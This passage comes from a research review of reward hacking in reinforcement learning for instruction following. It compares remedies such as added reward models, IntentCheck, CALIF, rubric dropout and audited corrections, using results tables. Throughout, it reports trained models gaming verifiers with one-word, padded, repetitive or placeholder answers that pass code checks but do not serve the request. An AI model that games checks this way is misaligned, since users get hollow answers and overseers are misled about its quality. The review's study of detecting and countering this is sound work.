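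The pattern of a verifier's errors can matter far more than their rate. Gupta and Joshi report that one model reached 72.02% on a mathematics test when its verifier reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% without errors. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, from 85.6% with a sound verifier. A difference between the judge and the noisy code would show that the pattern matters, but someone would still have to read the disputed answers to identify the pattern.

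Judges' error rates also change as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them grew stronger. Here code can decide every checkable constraint, so the researcher can easily compare the judge with the code at each step and update the noisy run's error rates. Each condition also needs several runs, because five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed in one study Gupta and Joshi review.

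Existing experiments only partly test for this shift. Peng and colleagues scored the same checkable constraints with code in one run and a judge in another, but the judge was much less accurate, and they compared the runs on compliance benchmarks. *Agent World Model* (2026) trained tool-using agents with a judge alone, code alone, or a judge that also received the code's findings. It describes code alone as better than the judge alone, but code scored higher on one of four measures for the smallest model, three for the middle one and none for the largest. The judge's accuracy again didn't match the code's, and the experiment compared task success rather than a fuzzy quality such as tone.

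### Length, judge errors and conflicting constraints

Even in a well-designed comparison, a judge's preference for longer answers can make a change in length look like a change in quality. Researchers can control for this by comparing only answers of similar length. But if training has shortened a full explanation to one word, the lost length is part of the harm, and matching would exclude that answer because it has no counterpart of similar length. Researchers should report the result with and without matching for length, and have people rate some of the answers.

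Unequal gains are particularly easy to produce by accident, because judge errors shrink measured improvements. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 20% of unfriendly answers and wrongly rejects 20% of friendly ones, so its *J* is 0.6. If the true share of friendly answers rises from 60% to 75%, the share measured by the judge rises only from 56% to 65%. If length compliance also rises by 15 points, a code check would measure the full gain, and the model would seem to have improved more on length than on friendliness. Dividing the judge's 9-point gain by 0.6 recovers the true 15 points, but this correction requires measuring the judge's error rates both before and after training.

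Ceiling effects can work in the other direction. A five-point gain from 90% to 95% removes half of all failures, while one from 60% to 65% removes only an eighth. A researcher using fit criteria can avoid this fairly easily by raising the minimum length until the starting model meets it about as often as it satisfies the fuzzy wording.

A constraint that conflicts with the request can force a model to lose some quality by obeying it. To measure that loss separately, a researcher can sample many answers to each constrained prompt from the starting model and keep those that pass. This will often produce enough passing answers. Peng and colleagues found that two starting models could satisfy over 20% more of IFEval with 64 attempts than with one. If these answers are clearly better than the trained model's passing answers to the same prompts, the constraint did not force the trained model's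 decline in quality. For constraints that the starting model never meets, a skilled writer would have to write the answers used for comparison.

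## Which changes to training counter the shift, and what do they cost?

If the starting model can already write good answers that pass the checks, training could make those answers more common without making the rest worse. A reward from code alone doesn't favor them, because the one-word answer "config" earns as much as a full explanation. Some remedies only rebalance a developer's existing scores, by weakening the reward for the measurable task, normalizing scores separately, or limiting each prompt to one fuzzy constraint. Others add information about whether an answer serves the request, or keep a fixed list of criteria from becoming easy to exploit.

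### Adding a reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues combined their code checks with the score of a reward model trained on general preferences. If *V* is the reward from the checks and *S* is the reward model's score, the final reward *F* is

- *V* + 1 if *V* > 0 and *S* > 7
- *V* − 0.5 if *V* > 0 and *S* ≤ 7
- *V* if *V* ≤ 0

They chose 7 because it is close to this reward model's average score. On a prompt with one constraint worth 1 point, a good answer that passes earns 2, a poor answer that passes earns 0.5, and an answer that fails earns 0, however good it is.

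The effect on a poor answer is larger than it looks from these numbers, because GRPO compares each answer with its group. Suppose a group has four answers, and one good and one poor answer pass the code check while the other good and poor answers fail it. With code alone, the poor answer that passes has an advantage of +1, so training makes it more likely. Adding the reward model lowers that advantage to −0.15, so training makes the answer slightly less likely.

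| Benchmark | Before training | Code alone | Code and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Adding the reward model avoided about 84% of the loss on AlpacaEval but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the constraint scores as "slightly lower" than with code alone, which understates a difference of more than 14 points on IFBench. The scores may be lower partly because the rule lets quality outweigh a constraint. On a prompt with three constraints worth 1 point each, a good answer that meets two earns 3 points, while a poor answer that meets all three earns 2.5.

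Training with the combined reward was also shorter, at 1,100 steps with 8 responses per prompt, compared with about 2,000 steps and 16 responses in the general setup. Less training may therefore explain part of the smaller constraint gain and part of the preserved quality. The released Tülu 3 had a similar balance of constraint following and quality after its own RLVR stage, so a developer might get much the same result by emphasizing constraints less.

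This remedy also has an advantage on AlpacaEval, which measures the kind of overall preference that reward models predict. The team did not report quality ratings for this model's responses to constrained prompts, where answers that meet the constraints but have little substance would appear.

### Requiring the answer to serve the request

Guo and colleagues give a response no reward unless it does what the user wanted. In a step they call IntentCheck, a judge model infers the user's intent and checks whether the response fulfills it. The reward is 1 if the response passes IntentCheck, every code check and every fuzzy criterion, and 0 otherwise, so the placeholder `<<title>>` gets 0.

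IntentCheck roughly halved the hack rate on the trap prompts. A judge with 7 billion parameters reduced it nearly as much as one with 32 billion. But the 7B model's average on twelve general benchmarks fell from 66.95 to 64.70 when it learned from the smaller judge, while it rose slightly, to 67.18, with the larger one.

To avoid groups in which no response passed everything, the team had Qwen2.5-32B answer each prompt eight times and kept only the prompts for which one to four answers passed. Without this difficulty filter, the trained 7B model scored 4.62 points lower on IFEval.

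The full recipe raised the 7B model's IFEval score from 72.6 to 83.7. On FollowBench, which a different model graded, its score rose from 72.0% to 81.3% on style constraints and from 60.7% to 73.3% on format constraints, but fell from 57.6% to 48.8% on content constraints. The drop may be chance, since it amounts to about 11 answers out of 125 and the 32B model improved slightly on the same constraints. It is still a reason for caution because IntentCheck should protect content.

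The WildBench score rose from 18.3 to 30.7, but this large gain is weaker evidence of better answers than it looks, because the grader, Qwen2.5-32B, also supplied the judged part of the reward.

The judge ran for about 35 hours on eight GPUs of its own, the same number the team used to train the 7B model. The judge also evaluated the fuzzy criteria on these GPUs, so a developer who already uses a judge for those would need less extra compute to add IntentCheck.

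### Keeping answers plausible with CALIF

Yoon and colleagues designed CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following) to protect quality without a judge. It is the modified reward that led a model to put "!?!?" in front of full definitions instead of bare terms. CALIF uses the starting model to estimate how plausible a response is as an answer to the request alone.

Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The software hides the constraints and calculates the average log-probability per token of both answers. The value for the constrained answer, ℓ₀, becomes a lower bound, and the value for the unconstrained answer, ℓ₁, becomes an upper bound. During training, the software calculates the same average, ℓ, for each new response. If *v* is the share of constraints the response meets, its reward is

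- *v* if ℓ < ℓ₀
- *v* + 0.1 if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and *v* > 0
- 0 if ℓ > ℓ₁

A response below the lower bound is less plausible than the starting model's answer under the same constraints, so it gets no bonus. A response above the upper bound is more predictable than a natural answer with no constraints, which suggests repetition. Suppose the solar-panel prompt has a lower bound of −1.6 and an upper bound of −1.1. Four answers with invented values for ℓ would score as follows.

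| Answer | Meets the 160-word minimum? | ℓ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full explanation | Yes | −1.3 | 1.1 |
| A list of 160 unrelated words | Yes | −6.0 | 1.0 |
| A short explanation, then one sentence repeated | Yes | −0.5 | 0 |
| A good explanation of 150 words | No | −1.3 | 0 |

Sometimes the constrained answer is the more probable of the two, which puts the lower bound above the upper one. CALIF then gives no bonus on that prompt but still gives 0 to any response above ℓ₁.

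With CALIF, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 34.64% on average across the five settings, and average quality ended at 4.59 out of 10, slightly above its starting level. CALIF therefore kept about 43% of the constraint gain that code alone produced, without the loss of quality. In head-to-head comparisons of the two trained models' answers, judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, CALIF's won 1,065, lost 222 and tied 213.

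CALIF also raised ComplexBench scores for fuzzy requirements, those about meaning, by 1.4 to 4.0 points across all five settings. Usefulness moved by less than one point in either direction, so CALIF preserved it more than improved it. These results are the best evidence that a developer can reward code checks without a trade-off.

### How can such a small bonus work?

In the table above, the list of unrelated words earns nearly as much as the full explanation. The next table shows the advantages under each reward for the earlier group of four answers, in which one good and one poor answer pass and one of each fails. It assumes that only the good answers qualify for CALIF's bonus.

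| Answer | Code alone | Added reward model | IntentCheck | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, passes | +1.00 | +1.68 | +1.73 | +1.09 |
| Poor, passes | +1.00 | −0.15 | −0.58 | +0.90 |
| Good, fails | −1.00 | −0.76 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Poor, fails | −1.00 | −0.76 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

In this group, CALIF still makes the poor passing answer more likely. Its bonus matters much more when all the responses meet the same share of constraints. Code alone then gives no signal, so the bonus is the only difference between the responses' rewards, and GRPO magnifies that difference by dividing by the standard deviation. If a group has four passing answers and two get the bonus, those two have advantages of +1 and the others −1, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001.

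This probably explains why the size of the bonus had little effect on quality. Yoon and colleagues tried bonuses from 0.001 to 1 on the smallest Qwen3 model without thinking, and quality stayed near its starting level each time.

### Why simpler versions failed

The team tested several simpler rewards on that same small model.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average length in tokens |
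|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Code alone | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |
| Direct bonus for probability | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |

The direct bonus grows with a response's average probability per token, which the model can easily raise by repeating itself. Once a sentence has appeared a few times, the model can predict the next copy almost perfectly. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5, and the model adds 300 repeated tokens that average −0.1. The overall average rises to −0.45, and the bonus nearly triples. In the actual run, only 17.7% of two-token sequences in the answers were unique, down from 71.3% before training.

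Without the lower bound, improbable answers like "config" get the same bonus as good ones, so the result is much like training on code alone. Without the upper bound, repetitive answers keep their reward, but the damage is smaller than with the direct bonus because repetition adds nothing to the reward once an answer is above the lower bound.

Each bound comes from a single random answer, which could make it unreliable. The team also estimated the bounds from eight answers of each kind, once with a narrower region and once with a wider one, and got similar results.

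Another simple option is to strengthen the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a penalty 50 times the normal size, quality stayed at 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%. The penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. Guo and colleagues also found that the hack rate stayed high when they used a drift penalty without IntentCheck.

### CALIF or a judge?

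Yoon and colleagues also replaced the likelihood region with a judge. A response got the same 0.1 bonus if it met at least one constraint and the judge rated it above that judge's average. They tested two judges, the starting model and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Model | Bonus from | Constraint satisfaction | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.78% | 5.23 |
| | Starting model as judge | 28.11% | 4.64 |
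| | Larger judge | 26.89% | 5.43 |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking | CALIF | 43.33% | 4.95 |
| | Starting model as judge | 39.33% | 5.23 |
| | Larger judge | 41.00% | 5.32 |

Training with judges produced higher quality scores in three of the four comparisons but lower constraint satisfaction in all four. The quality scores are somewhat biased toward the judges, which used the same rating prompt in training that GPT-5.6 Sol used in the evaluation. CALIF beat both judges on all nine measures from other benchmarks with Tülu, and on six of them with Qwen3.

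CALIF's main advantage is that it needs less compute. The starting model only reads each response once to calculate its probability, which is much faster than writing a verdict. Many training setups already keep the starting model in memory for the drift penalty. The two answers per prompt are generated only once, before training, but that means about 190,000 answers for this training set.

CALIF depends on the starting model answering requests well. A false explanation of solar panels can be as probable as a true one, and an answer much better than the starting model's usual style may fall outside the region. CALIF could in principle protect a fuzzy constraint such as "friendly", because a cold answer is less probable when the request asks for a friendly one. The team hid only the checkable constraints when it calculated probabilities, so any request about tone stayed in the prompt. It did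 not measure tone separately.

### Changing the criteria at every step

When a judge grades a rubric, the model can learn a shortcut that satisfies the same criterion on every prompt, such as opening each answer with a tidy summary to count as "well organized". *Rubric Dropout* makes such a shortcut pay off less reliably. At each training step, the software ignores a random share of the rubric's criteria, often half, and always keeps at least three:

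reward = (Σ *m*·*w*·*s*) / (Σ *m*·*w*)

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, *s* is 1 if the judge decides the response meets the criterion, and *m* is 1 if the criterion is in use at this step and 0 if not. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same selection of criteria. Otherwise, one response could beat another because the software ignored the criteria that the winning response failed.

Over many steps the dropped criteria average out, so the expected reward still favors the same responses, but the noise changes. Suppose one response leads its group by 3 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of three criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being used, both lead by 1.5 points on average, but the first lead has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the second only 0.87. The model should therefore learn more slowly from a trick that satisfies one criterion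 than from broad improvement. The researchers offer this as intuition and have not shown that it is the mechanism.

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. If three criteria all ask for a clear structure, independent dropout at a rate of one half removes all three 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears about half the time.

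The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade their answers to other prompts. Without dropout, the 8B model's medical score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The table gives Claude's average scores for steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical | Science |
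|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropping 60% of the criteria reduced the medical score to 27.7%, probably because too few remained to cover what makes an answer good. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science prompts, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

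On medical prompts, the peaks were about the same, at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with it, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from dropout there. Dropout mainly protects against training for too long, and monitoring a warning sign such as the self-internalization gap might give much of the same protection.

The smaller gains are also uncertain because nearly every result comes from one run. The exception is the 4B medical model with half the criteria dropped, which scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in a repeat. The model scored 23.2% without dropout, so the repeat did not reproduce the apparent three-point gain. The seven-point gain in science is larger than the difference between these two runs.

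Dropout adds no judge calls, but the experiments tested it only on rubrics graded by a judge. It would probably do little to prevent empty compliance with code checks. "Config" passes the limit on repeated words, and if it also passes every other check, it gets full marks whichever checks the software drops.

### Auditing answers that passed

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that feedback from the verifier alone can't guarantee a fix. Suppose a length check accepts both full explanations and padded ones, and one group of users wants the explanations while another, however implausibly, wants the padding. The check produces the same rewards for both groups, so a method that uses only those rewards must treat the two groups alike. If it reduces the wrong answers for one group, it reduces the right answers for the other.

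The proof rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible purpose, but knowledge of the actual purpose can get around this limit. CALIF, for example, assumes that the starting model's answers show roughly what a good answer looks like. A drift penalty may sometimes help, but it gives no such guarantee.

Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits, which reveal whether an answer that passed the verifier was actually correct. Their method, projected audit correction, then makes the audited wrong answers less likely. Doing this directly can also suppress correct answers, because the model uses the same weights for both. The correction therefore leaves out any change that would affect the overall pass rate:

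*u* = −λ(∇*p*ₑ − [(*g*·∇*p*ₑ) / (*g*·*g*)] *g*)

In this formula, *u* is the correction to the model's weights and λ is its strength. The vector *g* is the direction that raises the pass rate fastest, and ∇*p*ₑ is the direction that most increases the audited errors.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and only the first affects the pass rate. If the quickest way to reduce errors is to lower the first weight and raise the second, the correction only raises the second, so the pass rate stays where ordinary training would have put it. Every answer that passes is either correct or an error, so any fall in errors caused by the correction means an equal rise in correct answers.

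The guarantee requires several conditions:

- The verifier must accept every correct answer.
- The audits must be accurate and cover all the errors the model makes. A smaller sample can also work if it points the correction in nearly the same direction.
- The correction must be stronger than the pressure toward errors from the ordinary reward.
- The result applies exactly only to very small training steps with no sampling noise.

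Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, using a task of replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it passed the check. The researchers first taught the model a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and failures, then trained it for 20 rounds.

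With plain GRPO, 99.4% of answers passed on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The correction raised the share of correct answers to 97.2% with an audit of every passing answer, and to 95.2% with an audit of a random quarter. The partial audit is the more useful result because a developer could rarely check everything.

Auditing would be much harder for instruction following. An auditor can compare a digit answer with the known solution, but would have to judge whether an explanation of solar panels serves a child. Yoon and colleagues' longer runs produced about three million responses each. If half of those passed and people audited a quarter of them at two minutes each, one run would take about 12,700 hours to audit. A developer would have to audit far fewer responses or use an automated judge, whose mistakes would weaken the correction.

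### What requirements engineering suggests

A requirements engineer would try to fix the specification before changing the algorithm, for example by writing several fit criteria for each intent. For "explain it fully", a developer could require at least 160 words, no repeated sentence, at least 90 different words, and a mention of both sunlight and electricity. A response that repeats "sun" 160 times would meet the word count but fail the other three criteria.

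Extra criteria also reject some good answers. For example, a criterion against repetition might reject an explanation for children that repeats a line on purpose. If each of five criteria wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject about 23%. The developer can also leave one criterion out of the reward and use it to detect shortcuts.

No team has compared training with one code check per intent to training with several. The nearest evidence is from Guo and colleagues, who replaced their judge's checklist with a single question. This lowered the 7B model's IFEval score by 4.25 points and its average on general benchmarks by 3.15 points. Their checklist covered fuzzy criteria, so the result may not apply to code checks.

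Engineers also choose a verification method for each requirement when they write it. For the solar-panel prompt, a developer could check the length with code, ask a judge separately about tone and accuracy, and have parents read a sample of answers to see whether children understand them. VerIF, which combines code with a judge, is a simple version of this. Choosing a method for each requirement, including human review for some, remains untested in training.

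The easiest suggestion to carry out is to leave out constraints nobody would ask for. Before adding a constraint to the training set, someone could write down who would want it and why, as in a user story. A ban on commas might stay in if the text has to go into a comma-separated file. An instruction to copy part of the prompt instead of answering it would probably be left out of an ordinary chat request.

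Removing contrived constraints from training looks promising because results were milder with Peng and colleagues' prompts, whose limits came from real answers, but no team has tested this change on its own. It would probably lower IFBench scores, since the benchmark tests odd constraints and Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on a wider variety of constraints helps models follow new ones. A lower score could matter to a company that reports the benchmark, though not much to users who never make such requests.

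### Comparing the remedies

The figures below come from separate experiments with different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Figures in brackets are for training on code alone.

| Remedy | Constraint gain | Quality change | Extra cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added reward model | IFBench 25.5 → 30.0 (44.6) | AlpacaEval 33.5 → 31.6 (21.3) | A second model scores responses | The model may learn to exploit the reward model |
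| IntentCheck | IFEval 72.6 → 83.7 for the 7B model with the full recipe | Hack rate 14.53% → 7.60% with IntentCheck added | Eight GPUs for the judge | Judge errors; a good answer that misses one constraint earns nothing |
| CALIF | IFBench 26.98 → 34.64 (44.93) | 4.51 → 4.59 out of 10 (2.96) | Two answers per prompt beforehand, then one reading of each response | Depends on the starting model; plausible falsehoods can earn the bonus |
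| Bonus from a judge | 1.7 to 4.0 points below CALIF on IFBench | From 0.59 below CALIF to 0.37 above it | A judge's verdict on each response | Judge errors |
| Stronger drift penalty | IFBench 22.22 → 23.00 (41.44) | 3.98 → 3.98 (2.16) | Almost none | The model learns very little |
| Rubric dropout | Untested with code checks | Late in training, 1.9 points higher in medicine and 7.0 in science than without dropout | No extra judge calls | Quality still falls after its peak |
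| Projected audit correction | Untested on instruction following | Correct digit answers: 95.2% with a quarter audited, 2.2% with plain GRPO | Accurate verdicts on many passing answers | Inaccurate or incomplete audits weaken it |
| Several fit criteria per intent | Untested in training | Untested in training | Writing more checks | Each check can reject good answers |
| A verification method for each requirement | Tested only as code for hard constraints and a judge for soft ones | Same limited test | Planning, judge calls and some human reading | People can check only a small sample |
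| Leaving out contrived constraints | Untested; IFBench would probably fall | Untested in training | Reviewing the constraint list | Ordinary constraints still allow shortcuts such as padding |
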